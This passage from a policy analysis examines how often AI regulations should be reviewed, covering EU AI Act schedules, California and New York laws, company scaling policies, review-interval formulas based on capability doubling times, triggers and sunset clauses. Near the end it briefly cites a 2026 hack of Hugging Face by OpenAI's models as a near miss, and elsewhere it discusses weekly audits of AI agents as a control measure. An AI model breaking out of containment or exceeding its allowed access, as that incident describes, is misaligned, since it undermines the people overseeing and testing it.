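| Yearly | While the Commission's delegated powers last | Prohibited practices and the list of high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk |
| 2 August 2028 | Every four years | The broad areas that contain the high-risk uses, transparency duties, supervision, and standards for energy-efficient models |
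| 2 August 2028 | No | Powers and resources of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator |
| 2 August 2029 | Every four years | The Act as a whole |
| 2 August 2031 | No | Enforcement |

None of these reviews is specifically about the compute threshold. The 2029 review of the whole Act could include it, but by then the Act will have been in force for five years. The Commission must also propose amendments whenever necessary, in light of developments in technology, but this duty has no deadline.

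The omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not the reviews. Duties for the uses on the high-risk list, such as some AI systems for hiring or border control, were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. The evaluation due in August 2028 will therefore draw on eight months of experience instead of two years. For AI in regulated products, the duties begin on the day the evaluation is due.

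Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. To avoid this problem, a legislature could schedule the first review for a set time after the duties start to apply.

### The first yearly review

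The European Commission has published one yearly review, its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It came out on 20 May 2026, but its evidence was about a year old. The Commission had consulted member states in May and June 2025 and analysed incidents from January 2024 to the end of May 2025. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the length of tasks that AI models could complete grew more than six-fold between then and the report's publication.

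The Commission sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that draws mainly on media reports. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved closer analysis, and roughly two-thirds of those concerned practices that the Act prohibits or might need to prohibit. The database's summaries were often too short for the Commission to classify incidents confidently.

Most member states saw no need to change either list, largely because they had little experience with the rules. The prohibitions had applied only since February 2025, nobody could enforce them until August 2026, and the high-risk rules did not yet apply. The Commission concluded that a more substantial evaluation of the prohibitions would be possible only after they had applied for at least a year. More frequent reviews would not have helped, because evidence about how a rule works accumulates only as fast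 as the rule is enforced, however fast AI improves.

The review still identified a possible gap. The Act did not prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The omnibus added such a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Its recitals mention the duty to keep the prohibitions under review, but the review may have had little to do with the ban, because Parliament and the Council were already negotiating the omnibus when the Commission published its findings.

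Only the legislature can change the prohibitions. In this case an amending law was already in progress, and it still took eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to enter into force.

The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses by delegated act. A new use must fall within one of eight areas and pose at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. A doubling of some measure of capability would not by itself justify an addition.

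### Shorter cycles in the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has shorter cycles. The code is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027.

The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter had themselves suggested a two-year cycle. They wrote in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that regular updates would make the rules more predictable for developers. They also wanted a procedure for emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases. The Commission has said the AI Office may propose a streamlined process for reviews and updates.

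Between reviews of the code, its signatories must assess their overall safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. They must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

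Some events require an earlier update, such as a serious incident, further training that materially changes what a model can do, access to new tools, or an increase in inference compute. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. These triggers cover several kinds of progress that a threshold based on training compute would miss.

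Developers also run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points and must justify them. A trigger can be an amount of time, training compute or inference compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model. The code doesn't set a compute multiple, so one developer could test after every doubling of compute and another once a month.

The code also requires forecasts. For the main risks, a developer defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A measured doubling time could be useful if it describes the capability that defines the tier. For example, METR's time horizon might help to forecast progress in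 software engineering, but would be a poor basis for forecasting a model's knowledge of biology.

Reviews triggered by events depend on someone noticing the events. The experts who drafted the safety chapter warned in 2025 that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the office. They recommended a foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people.

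### California and New York

California's SB 53, as passed in September 2025, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. These include the definition of a frontier model, which contains the compute threshold. The department considers technological developments, scientific literature and international standards, and advises the legislature on changes, but it has no power to change the threshold.

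California therefore has a date for reviewing its threshold but needs a new law to change it. The EU can change its threshold without a new law but has no scheduled review. A regulator with both regular scheduled reviews and the power to change the threshold would have to decide regularly whether to change it, and could act on its decision.

Large developers in California must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they report to the state's emergency services office on their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Three months is shorter than most legal review cycles, but these reports inform the state without changing any rule.

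The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 likewise required large developers to review their safety protocols every year, considering changes in their models' capabilities and in industry practice. The interval did not depend on how many times capabilities had doubled that year.

### Company rules based on growth

Some AI companies once tied their safety evaluations to growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with gains in training efficiency. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required evaluations after every four-fold increase, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations after every two-fold increase or major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework,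 from May 2024, aimed for evaluations after every six-fold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The time that a multiple allows between evaluations follows from the growth rate:

months between evaluations = 12 × ln(multiple) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The table applies a slower and a faster estimate of growth in effective compute, 15-fold and 50-fold a year, to the three companies' multiples.

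| Company | Multiple | Interval at 15-fold a year | Interval at 50-fold a year | Separate time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 3.1 months | 2.1 months | None |
| Anthropic | 4 | 6.1 months | 4.3 months | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 7.9 months | 5.5 months | 3 months |

If effective compute had grown smoothly, the three-month limits at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would always have been reached before the compute multiples, so the multiples mattered mainly for sudden jumps. A developer that trained a model with 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor would have passed Anthropic's fourfold threshold twice, possibly within a few weeks.

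All three companies later loosened or replaced these rules. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the four-fold multiple but extended the limit for fine-tuning and similar improvements to six months. The third version of its policy, from February 2026, instead relies on risk reports every three to six months. In April 2025 OpenAI tied evaluations to the release of new frontier models and to significant changes in capability. In February 2025 Google DeepMind kept regular evaluations but dropped the six-fold multiple.

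### Why a company might give up a growth multiple

Estimates of training efficiency differ so widely that two careful teams could disagree about whether a model had passed a four-fold mark. Developers can reduce the disagreement by comparing their own models on the same tests, but the result then depends on the choice of tests.

Reasoning models also made the multiple less useful, because reinforcement learning improved them while adding little training compute. A developer can try to convert such gains into effective compute, but Anthropic measured them in calendar time in its 2024 policy because it had no precise metric for them.

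Equal multiples don't mean equal increases in danger either. One four-fold increase might make a model slightly better at programming, while another might enable it to complete the last step of a dangerous procedure. A strict multiple can also require time-consuming evaluations in the middle of training, when the developer has no release decision for them to inform, as it would just before a release.

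But flexible rules are harder to hold a company to. An outsider with enough information could check whether a company had tested its models after a four-fold increase, but would find it much harder to show that the company had broken a promise to test "regularly". Rules based on releases can also miss models that a company uses only internally, which may include its most capable ones. A company could therefore have good technical reasons to drop a multiple and still weaken its commitment.

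Combining several triggers would avoid some of these problems. The company could evaluate each model before release or extensive internal use, after any large measured jump in capability, and whenever a set number of months has passed since the last evaluation. Effective compute could still be one of several warning signs.

### Updates to the International AI Safety Report

Governments also need up-to-date evidence for their reviews. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the science by a large group of experts led by Bengio, began as a yearly publication in January 2025. The experts thought AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up, so they added two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025, before the second edition came out in February 2026.

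The updates show that experts can revise the evidence more often than legislatures revise the law, although no government has to act in response. A regulator that used such updates would not have to spend a year collecting basic evidence on AI capabilities before each review, but it would still need its own evidence on how its rules were working.

### The cycles compared

| Rule or document | What starts a review | How often | Who decides on changes | What can change without new legislation |
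|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | The Commission's judgement that a change is necessary | No set interval | Commission, subject to objection by Parliament or the Council | The threshold, benchmarks and indicators |
| EU list of high-risk uses | A date | Yearly | Commission, subject to the same objections | Uses within the eight existing areas |
| EU prohibited practices | A date | Yearly | Parliament and Council | Nothing |
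| EU code of practice | A date, or new developments | At least every two years | AI Office manages updates | The code's commitments |
| Model reports under the EU code | A date or a material change | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Developer | Risk assessments and safeguards |
| SB 53 definitions | A date | Yearly | California legislature | Nothing |
| RAISE Act safety protocols (June 2025 version) | A date | Yearly | Developer | The developer's own protocol |
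| Anthropic's 2023 evaluations | Four-fold growth in effective compute, or a date | At least every three months | Anthropic | The company's whole policy |
| International AI Safety Report | A date, or new developments | Yearly, with two updates in late 2025 | The report's experts | The evidence and its interpretation |

None of the laws in the table has a review interval based on a measured rate of progress. Legislatures chose whole numbers of years, which fit budgets and parliamentary calendars. The EU can amend its threshold in response to progress in algorithms and hardware, but this power isn't tied to any estimate of how fast either is improving.

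The early company policies tied evaluations to growth more directly, but their multiples of two, four and six were also round numbers. The highest allowed three times as much growth between evaluations as the lowest, though the three companies were developing similar models. To choose a multiple on better grounds, a company would need to know how much a model can improve before its last safety evaluation becomes unreliable.

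## How often should AI rules be reviewed when the doubling time is uncertain?

Legal scholars call the mismatch between fast technology and slow lawmaking the pacing problem. It leaves some risks under outdated rules and others under no rules. To calculate how often to review a rule, a legislature needs the doubling time and two other numbers. The tolerated growth factor, k, is the factor by which a measured quantity can grow before a rule based on its old value becomes unsuitable. The rulemaking lag, L, is the time from the start of a review until the revised rule takes effect.

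### From a doubling time to a review interval

Suppose that a regulator starts a review every R months, and that each review uses evidence from the month in which it begins. The revised rule takes effect L months later and stays in force for R months, until the next revision replaces it. By then, its evidence is R + L months old. A quantity that doubles every T months grows k-fold in T × log2(k) months, so the longest safe interval between the starts of reviews is

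R = T × log2(k) − L

If k is 8, a rule's evidence can be up to three doubling times old. The table applies this to three of METR's estimates of the doubling time for task length: the newest, the one for the period since 2023, and the one from its original study.

| Doubling time | Oldest suitable evidence | Review interval, 6-month lag | Review interval, 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10.8 months | 4.8 months | −1.2 months |
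| 4.3 months | 12.9 months | 6.9 months | 0.9 months |
| 7 months | 21 months | 15 months | 9 months |

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University argue in *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) that reviews should become more frequent in proportion to the expected rate of change, and less frequent the more they cost. The formula implies a more than proportional increase in frequency, because the lag stays the same when progress speeds up. With a six-month lag, halving the doubling time from 7 months to 3.5 cuts the interval between reviews from 15 months to 4.5, which more than triples the number of reviews needed. Bennear and Wiener also found at least 20 US laws that require reviews at fixed intervals, such as every four, five, eight or ten years, typically with no reason given for the interval.

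Some of the intervals in the table are shorter than the lag, so each review would have to start before the last one had finished. If the same staff do every review, they can start one every L months at best, and the evidence behind a rule will be up to 2L months old by the time the next revision replaces it. With a six-month lag, that is 12 months, which is acceptable at a doubling time of 4.3 months but not at 3.6. With a 12-month lag, it is 24 months, which is too long at all three doubling times.

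### What a negative interval means

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length grows about tenfold during a 12-month lag. The rule can tolerate only eightfold growth, so each revision is already out of date when it takes effect, however often the regulator starts a review. To fix this, the regulator can shorten the lag, write a rule that tolerates more growth, or plan for the models it expects instead of those it has seen.

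The interval is positive if the lag is shorter than 10.8 months. Raising k from 8 to 16 also makes it positive, because this adds one doubling time and changes the interval from −1.2 months to 2.4. A regulator might raise k by requiring developers to use the best available tests instead of naming particular ones, although that requirement is harder to enforce.

Planning ahead means basing the rule on a forecast for the date it takes effect. With a perfect forecast, the rule would stay suitable for 10.8 months after that date. But the time-horizon forecasts discussed earlier missed by factors of up to 4.4. A forecast that is too low by a factor of four uses up two of the three doublings the rule can tolerate, leaving it suitable for only 3.6 months.

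### Where the tolerated growth factor comes from

What an eight-fold increase means depends on the quantity being measured. An eight-fold longer time horizon takes a model from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a working day. Eight times as much training compute would cut a model's average prediction error by only about 10% under the illustrative scaling law used earlier. Even within one metric, the same factor can mean different things, as Nguyen and Fithian showed for short and long tasks.

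*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, quotes one developer's aim to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had "increased six times". The commitment gives no unit for performance, so nobody could use it to tell when an early evaluation was due.

Lawmakers can choose a meaningful factor by starting from a specific consequence, such as an ability that would defeat a safeguard. For example, a hypothetical law lets companies run AI agents on sensitive networks if staff audit the agents' activity every week. Security experts judge that weekly audits will stop being enough once agents can carry out intrusions that would take a skilled person 320 hours, because an agent could finish one between audits. If the best models have a time horizon of 40 hours, the factor k is 320/40, or 8.

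This calculation uses a 50% success rate, but an agent that succeeds one time in five could also be dangerous. If the odds of success fall with task length as they did for GPT-5, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete tasks of about 220 hours 20% of the time. That makes k about 1.5 instead of 8, so at a doubling time of 4.3 months, the audits would stop being enough in a little over two months instead of 13. The required success rate matters more here than whether the doubling time is 3.6 or 7 months.

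Foxphilip advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's curve more than the current point on it. That is reasonable for following a trend, but calculating k requires the current point. If the true horizon is 92 hours instead of 40, an error as large as ErnestScribbler considered possible, the audits will stop being enough about five months earlier. The error would cancel out only if the experts' figure of 320 hours were wrong by the same factor.

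The margin also shrinks between reviews. If a review keeps the weekly audits after the horizon has reached 100 hours, the remaining growth factor is only 3.2. A constant interval works only if each revision restores the original margin, for example by requiring more frequent audits. Otherwise, the regulator has to recalculate k at each review.

A review should also check whether the regulator is still measuring the right quantity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a metric that works now, such as pre-training compute, may work less well in a year. The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) criticizes thresholds based only on training compute more strongly than the draft did, and puts more emphasis on keeping thresholds up to date.

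### Choosing an interval when the doubling time is uncertain

With a six-month lag, the central doubling-time estimate of 4.3 months gives a review interval of 6.9 months. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, the rule will be out of date for the last two months of each cycle. Basing the interval on 3.6 months avoids this, but if the true doubling time is seven months, the regulator will review the rule about three times as often as it needs to.

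Even the fast end of the range depends on the choice of data. The 89-day doubling time in METR (2026) would give a review interval of less than three months. A regulator that always plans for the shortest published estimate could be reviewing its rules that often because of a single noisy measurement.

Another approach is to compare the costs of reviewing too late and too often. Suppose that k is 8 and the lag is six months, and that a legislature gives a 30% chance to a doubling time of 3.6 months, 50% to 4.3 and 20% to 7. Each month with an out-of-date rule causes $4 million of harm. The expected yearly cost is then

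(12 / R) × (cost of a review + $4 million × expected months out of date per cycle)

Reviewing a rule every 6.9 months leaves it out of date only at the fastest doubling time, for 2.1 months per cycle. That doubling time has a 30% probability, so the expected time out of date is 0.63 months per cycle, which adds an expected cost of $2.5 million. If a review costs $12 million, including what firms spend on adapting to the new rule, the yearly cost is 12/6.9 × (12 + 2.5), or about $25 million. The table repeats the calculation for other intervals and review costs.

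| Review interval | $3 million per review | $12 million per review | $30 million per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (fast estimate) | $7.5 million a year | $30 million | $75 million |
| 6.9 months (central estimate) | $9.6 million | $25 million | $57 million |
| 15 months (slow estimate) | $25 million | $32 million | $47 million |

Each interval is cheapest at one of the three review costs. The interval based on the fast estimate is cheapest if a review costs less than about $5.8 million, the harm from six weeks with an out-of-date rule. The interval based on the slow estimate is cheapest if a review costs more than about $20 million. At $30 million, reviews are barely worthwhile, because never reviewing the rule would cost $48 million a year.

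An outdated rule probably does more harm the longer it stays in place, which favours shorter review intervals. Checking whether the measured quantity has grown takes much less work than rewriting a rule, so a regulator could check at the shorter interval and start a full review only when the check shows that one is needed.

### Do scheduled reviews change rules?

These calculations all assume that a regulator changes a rule when it finds the rule is out of date. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US programmes that commit in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch and systematically gather new evidence for the purpose. They call this planned adaptation. Of 32 reported initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, only five qualified. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the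 researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. A road-safety programme studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had changed one.

The most developed of the five programmes sets US limits on air pollution. Since 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to review each limit every five years. Its staff summarise the science, outside experts check the summary, and officials then decide whether to change the limit. The agency has missed deadlines, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. But it has changed many limits, making some stricter and others looser.

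For airborne particles, the reviews also changed what EPA measures. It first limited all suspended particles, then those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, because studies had linked the smaller particles most strongly to ill health. Congress funded research specifically for the coming reviews. An AI regulator that could only raise or lower a compute threshold could not switch to a better measure in this way.

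GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) covered more than 1,300 reviews that US agencies completed from 2001 to 2006. Reviews required by law usually left the rule unchanged. Officials said voluntary reviews, such as those prompted by new technology or a petition, led to changes more often. At EPA, 63 of the 64 rule changes listed in December 2006 came from the agency's own initiative. The true difference is probably smaller, because agencies often did not report a voluntary review unless it changed something. Some required reviews also found nothing to change because the agency had already fixed the problem.

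A later GAO report with the same main title, *Reexamining Regulations* (2014), found more favourable results: more than 90% of 246 completed reviews led agencies to revise, clarify or remove regulatory text. Presidential orders required agencies to plan such reviews, but the agencies chose which rules to review. They had planned more than 650 reviews in total and may have finished the easiest ones first.

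US bank regulators must review their rules at least once every ten years. GAO's *Bank Regulatory Reviews* (2026) found that it was often unclear whether these reviews had led to any changes. Some of the changes described in the regulators' 2017 report had begun before the review or came from other laws. The regulators also had no documented procedure for deciding which problems warranted action.

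Bennear and Wiener's interviews suggest that agencies are more likely to carry out reviews when a law requires them "every X years" rather than "periodically". Fixed dates work best when change is steady and the regulator has the evidence and power to act on its findings. They fail when AI makes a large advance just after a review, or when reviews become a formality. A law could make a formality less likely by requiring the regulator to publish the current value of the measured quantity, the value at which the safeguard would fail, and its reasons for keeping or changing the rule.

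### Starting a review with a trigger

A trigger starts a review when a measured event occurs. If the revised rule takes L months to arrive, the trigger has to go off well before the danger level:

trigger level = danger level / 2^(L/T)

In the audit example, the danger level is a horizon of 320 hours. With a six-month lag, the review has to start at about 122 hours if the doubling time is 4.3 months, or at 101 hours if it is 3.6. With a 12-month lag and a doubling time of 3.6 months, it has to start at 32 hours. The best models have already passed that level, so a trigger can't fix a lag that is too long either.

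The main advantage of a trigger is that it adjusts to the actual pace of progress. With a trigger at 101 hours, the review starts after about five months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and after about nine months if it is seven. A regulator following a calendar based on the faster doubling time would start a review after about five months in both cases. Triggers therefore work best when progress is erratic but easy to measure.

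But measurements can come late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what an AI system can do only after it has been trained or even deployed. METR skips some models and may take a while to publish results for others. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the recent models without a published horizon. Any delay adds to the lag, so at a doubling time of 4.3 months, a three-month delay would lower the trigger in the audit example from 122 hours to 75.

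A test may also be too easy to show that models have reached the trigger level. METR's old task suite had this problem from May 2026 until a new suite replaced it in November. A trigger at 100 hours would have been useless during those six months, when a doubling time of 4.3 months would have almost tripled the horizon. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A law could therefore require a review whenever a test can no longer measure the best models.

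Companies might also manipulate the results. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes that companies can inflate their benchmark scores by tuning their models to the tests or reporting only their best results. If a high score brought new legal duties, companies would instead have a reason to keep scores low, for example by testing a model without its best tools.

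Independent evaluators could run the tests, but they might not be free to publish their evidence, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and a law could let such a conclusion trigger a review. But the regulator would probably need to see the underlying evidence to defend a new duty in court.

Triggers that companies write for themselves can also miss gradual change. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that companies can continuously adjust internal AI systems in ways that each look minor but together change capabilities significantly. For example, 22 updates that each lengthen a model's horizon by 10% would together make it about eight times as long. A trigger should therefore measure change from the last version the company fully assessed, not from the version just before.

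Companies can also reword their triggers. *Silent Revision* records a change to one developer's threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI development. The threshold had covered a model that "can or has been used" for this purpose, but the revised text covers only one that "has been used", so it applies only after the acceleration has happened.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a trigger based on the speed of progress, modelled on rules that make banks build up larger capital buffers during booms. Duties would tighten when a "Capability Surge Index" showed unusually fast progress and relax in slower periods. The paper argues that developers would find it harder to time their releases around moving thresholds than fixed ones, and that rules which relax during plateaus are more likely to survive changes of government.

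But the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether a particular safeguard still works. If the index measures percentage growth, it stays flat while the horizon doubles at a steady rate. In the audit example, models would reach the danger level after 13 months without any surge. If progress then stopped at 400 hours, relaxing the duties would be a mistake, because weekly audits would still not be enough. A change in speed is a better reason to change the time between reviews than to change the duties.

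### Shortening the lag by delegating power

A legislature can keep the main duties in the law and put the thresholds, tests and indicators in a technical annex that a regulator can amend. If this cuts the lag from 12 months to 6, every review interval can be six months longer. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, gaining the same six months through a more tolerant rule would require raising k from 8 to about 25.

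McCray and colleagues suggest studying the committee that sets US interest rates, which regularly reviews a single number. Meeting every few weeks is useful because the committee can change that number without a long rulemaking process. Delegation also suits narrow technical questions, such as which test suite to use, but it is less suitable for deciding how much risk the public should accept.

The regulator may also choose not to use its power. The European Commission, for example, had not used its power over its compute threshold by July 2026. Industry influence is another danger, because large companies can afford to contest every amendment. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups avoid reopening old rules because they expect to be at a disadvantage in repeated contests. In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified, the people who assess the evidence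 are separate from those who change the rule, which makes it harder for lobbying to affect the assessment.

Frequent amendments are also hard on companies. If a company needs four months to adapt to each new rule and the rule changes every 4.8 months, it has less than a month of stability in each cycle. McCray and colleagues suspect that firms would rather have a badly designed rule than one that keeps changing. A regulator could let amendments take effect on only one day each year, but this would add an average of six months to the lag, which cancels the gain from delegation in this example.

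### Combining triggers with a maximum interval

Dates and triggers mostly fail for different reasons, so a law can use both. A trigger can start a review early after a sudden advance, while a maximum interval ensures that one still happens if the trigger fails. In the audit example with a six-month lag, a review would start at the earliest of three events:

- Independent tests show a 50% horizon of 100 hours.
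- The test suite can no longer measure the best models.
- Seven months have passed since the last review began.

Lawmakers can base the maximum interval between reviews on the central estimate of the doubling time, because the trigger will prompt an earlier review if capability grows faster. If they doubt that the trigger will work, a maximum of five months is safer.

This combination works best when the regulator can measure the relevant ability now but can't be sure it will always be able to. Its main weakness is the workload, since noisy triggers could start several reviews in quick succession. In GAO's 2007 report, every agency named a lack of time and resources as the most critical barrier to carrying out reviews. A quick check after each trigger could filter out false alarms before the regulator commits to a full review.

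If the lag is 12 months, even this combination is too slow at the fastest doubling time. The legislature can instead write the response into the law in advance, for example by requiring daily rather than weekly audits once models pass a stated horizon. The lag then shrinks to the time companies need to comply, because no further rulemaking is necessary. If compliance takes two months, the trigger can be as high as about 220 hours at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

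Writing the response in advance means choosing it before anyone has seen the models it will apply to. A false alarm would also impose costs immediately. This approach is therefore best for duties that a regulator can easily reverse, such as more frequent audits.

### Should reviews follow harm and adoption instead?

Another view is that lawmakers should pay more attention to how widely people use models and what harm results, and less to what models can do in tests. Adoption often grows more slowly than capability, and it has limits. CFG reports that 23% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT by February 2024. That share could double only twice more, to 92%, however fast the models improved.

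The same formula works for adoption. Suppose the number of hospitals using an AI diagnostic tool doubles every 18 months, the rules still work after four-fold growth, and the lag is 12 months. Reviewing the rules every 2 × 18 − 12 = 24 months would then be adequate, even if the length of tasks that the best models can do grew nearly 50-fold in that time.

Air safety shows how well a system based on observed harm can work. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every US civil aviation accident and advises regulators on what to change. In 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft, Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator. The board has issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and McCray and colleagues report that authorities have implemented more than 80%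 of them.

Such a system needs reliable reports of harm. The US drug regulator has long asked doctors to report side effects of medicines already on sale. But a busy doctor has to suspect the drug, question their own choice of treatment, and take the time to file a report. Harm from AI could be just as easy to miss if the only people who recognise it have little reason to report it.

The main disagreement is over whether harm depends on the number of users or on the most that a single user can do. Unfair hiring decisions affect more people as more employers use AI, but regulators can learn from early cases what to fix, so they can review these rules as adoption grows. If a model can help one person carry out a catastrophic attack, slow adoption offers little protection, and waiting for evidence of harm could mean waiting for the attack. Regulators therefore have to review rules against such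 attacks as models become more capable, even if few people use them.

Near misses can give regulators evidence about severe risks before a disaster. Transportation safety boards study near misses as well as crashes. Similarly, an incident like the 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models could trigger a review of the rules for containing AI systems during testing, whatever the current doubling time.

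## When should an AI rule expire?

A rule with a review clause stays in force if the legislature skips the review or does nothing after it, while a rule with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default, but that it matters a great deal because passing any law takes so much work. In the United States, it usually takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature.

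A sunset clause favours whoever gains when the rule ends. Suppose 55% of each chamber supports a safety rule for AI developers, but the chair of an important committee opposes it. If the rule is permanent, the chair can't do much, because opponents need a majority to repeal it. If the rule is about to expire, the chair may be able to end it by not scheduling a renewal vote. A permanent rule gives its supporters a similar advantage. According to Gersen, Elbridge Gerry argued in the first Congress that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal of a tax law that had no expiry date.

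### What ends, and what replaces it

A sunset clause can cover a whole law or only some provisions, and expiry can be automatic or depend on a vote, as Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) explain. It also matters what applies afterwards:

- With full expiry, the whole law ends, including its definitions, its duties and the regulator's powers.
- With expiry of single provisions, the rest of the law stays in force. The US ban on certain assault weapons, for example, was a temporary part of a large crime law from 1994.
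- With a fallback, another rule replaces the one that expires. It can be an older version of the text or a default that the legislature wrote in advance.

Setting a fallback for when a law's threshold expires can change who wants a vote on a new one. Suppose a law's duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If that threshold expires without a fallback, the duties no longer apply to anyone, so developers who dislike them gain from delaying the vote. If the threshold instead drops to 10^25 FLOP, the duties apply to more developers, who then have a reason to press for a new threshold.

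Some sunset clauses depend on an event instead of a date. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) classifies these mainly by how much legal certainty they leave. For instance, an AI rule could end once independent tests show that a safeguard no longer works. But a faulty test would then end the rule by mistake. If the test triggered a review instead, the error would only waste some staff time.

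### The case for short sunsets

Lawmakers write AI rules knowing little about the models those rules will cover. The compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, for example, predate the first reasoning models. Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially useful for newly recognised risks, because they give legislators a set occasion to use what they have learned since passing them.

Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument about the US army. The Constitution limits military funding to two years at a time. Hamilton said this would force Congress to debate regularly whether to keep an army, and would give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously correct, since Congress might pass a temporary law more easily and debate its renewal less carefully.

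Expiry can also make outdated rules harder to defend. The Cato Institute's *Sunrises without Sunsets* argues that officials and interest groups have strong incentives to keep regulations that benefit them, and that automatic expiry could help overcome those incentives.

In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2015) examines whether sunset clauses and experimental legislation, which tries out a rule for a limited time, make the legal system too unpredictable. She argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and so provide enough certainty in the long run.

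An experiment teaches lawmakers little if they can't tell what caused the result. *Experimental regulations and regulatory sandboxes*, a later article by Ranchordás, warns that many experimental rules have this problem, and that their results may not apply elsewhere. Both problems would be severe for frontier AI, because there are too few leading developers for a good comparison group, and developers would have replaced the models an experiment covered by the time it ended.

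In an article on innovation, Ranchordás also recommends delaying some rules until more information about a product is available or people use it widely. If a coming technology might be dangerous, she suggests "sunrise clauses" that set out the legal constraints in advance. The earlier example of a law requiring daily audits once models pass a stated time horizon works in much the same way.

#### Do sunsets make agreement easier?

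Opponents might accept a bill more readily if they know they will get a second chance to defeat it. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested this idea in a randomised experiment with 1,639 US adults. Each participant read about a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with public insurance. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and it had no expiry date, a fixed expiry date, or an expiry that depended on an evaluation.

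Sunsets did not raise support for the laws overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but had no such effect on conservatives' support for liberal ones, which Underhill and Ayres call a "sucker" effect. The participants were members of the public, not legislators with votes to trade, and AI safety does not divide the parties as neatly as health policy. Even so, supporters of an AI rule should not assume that adding a sunset will win them votes.

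Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) argue in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* that legislators should not make a law temporary merely to overcome opposition.

### The case against short sunsets

Each expiry date is another chance for a rule to fail. Suppose that a legislature has a 90% chance of renewing a rule in time, whatever happened on earlier occasions. The rule's chance of lasting ten years without a gap depends on how often it expires:

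| Time between expiry dates | Renewals needed | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 90% |
| 3 years | 3 | 73% |
| 2 years | 4 | 66% |
| 1 year | 9 | 39% |
| 7 months | 17 | 17% |

In the earlier example of audits for AI agents, seven months was a reasonable maximum interval between reviews. But if the audit rule expired after seven months unless renewed, it would probably lapse. Legislatures therefore shouldn't set a sunset date using a review interval calculated from a doubling time.

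A gap in protection is also more serious if AI systems keep improving during it. At METR's rate since 2023, the length of tasks models can do would grow about sevenfold over a one-year lapse.

Expiry dates also lead to repeated lobbying, because a company that lost the original vote can try again every few years. Gersen notes that legislators can in turn extract benefits from the interests a law affects, which gives some of them a reason to prefer temporary laws.

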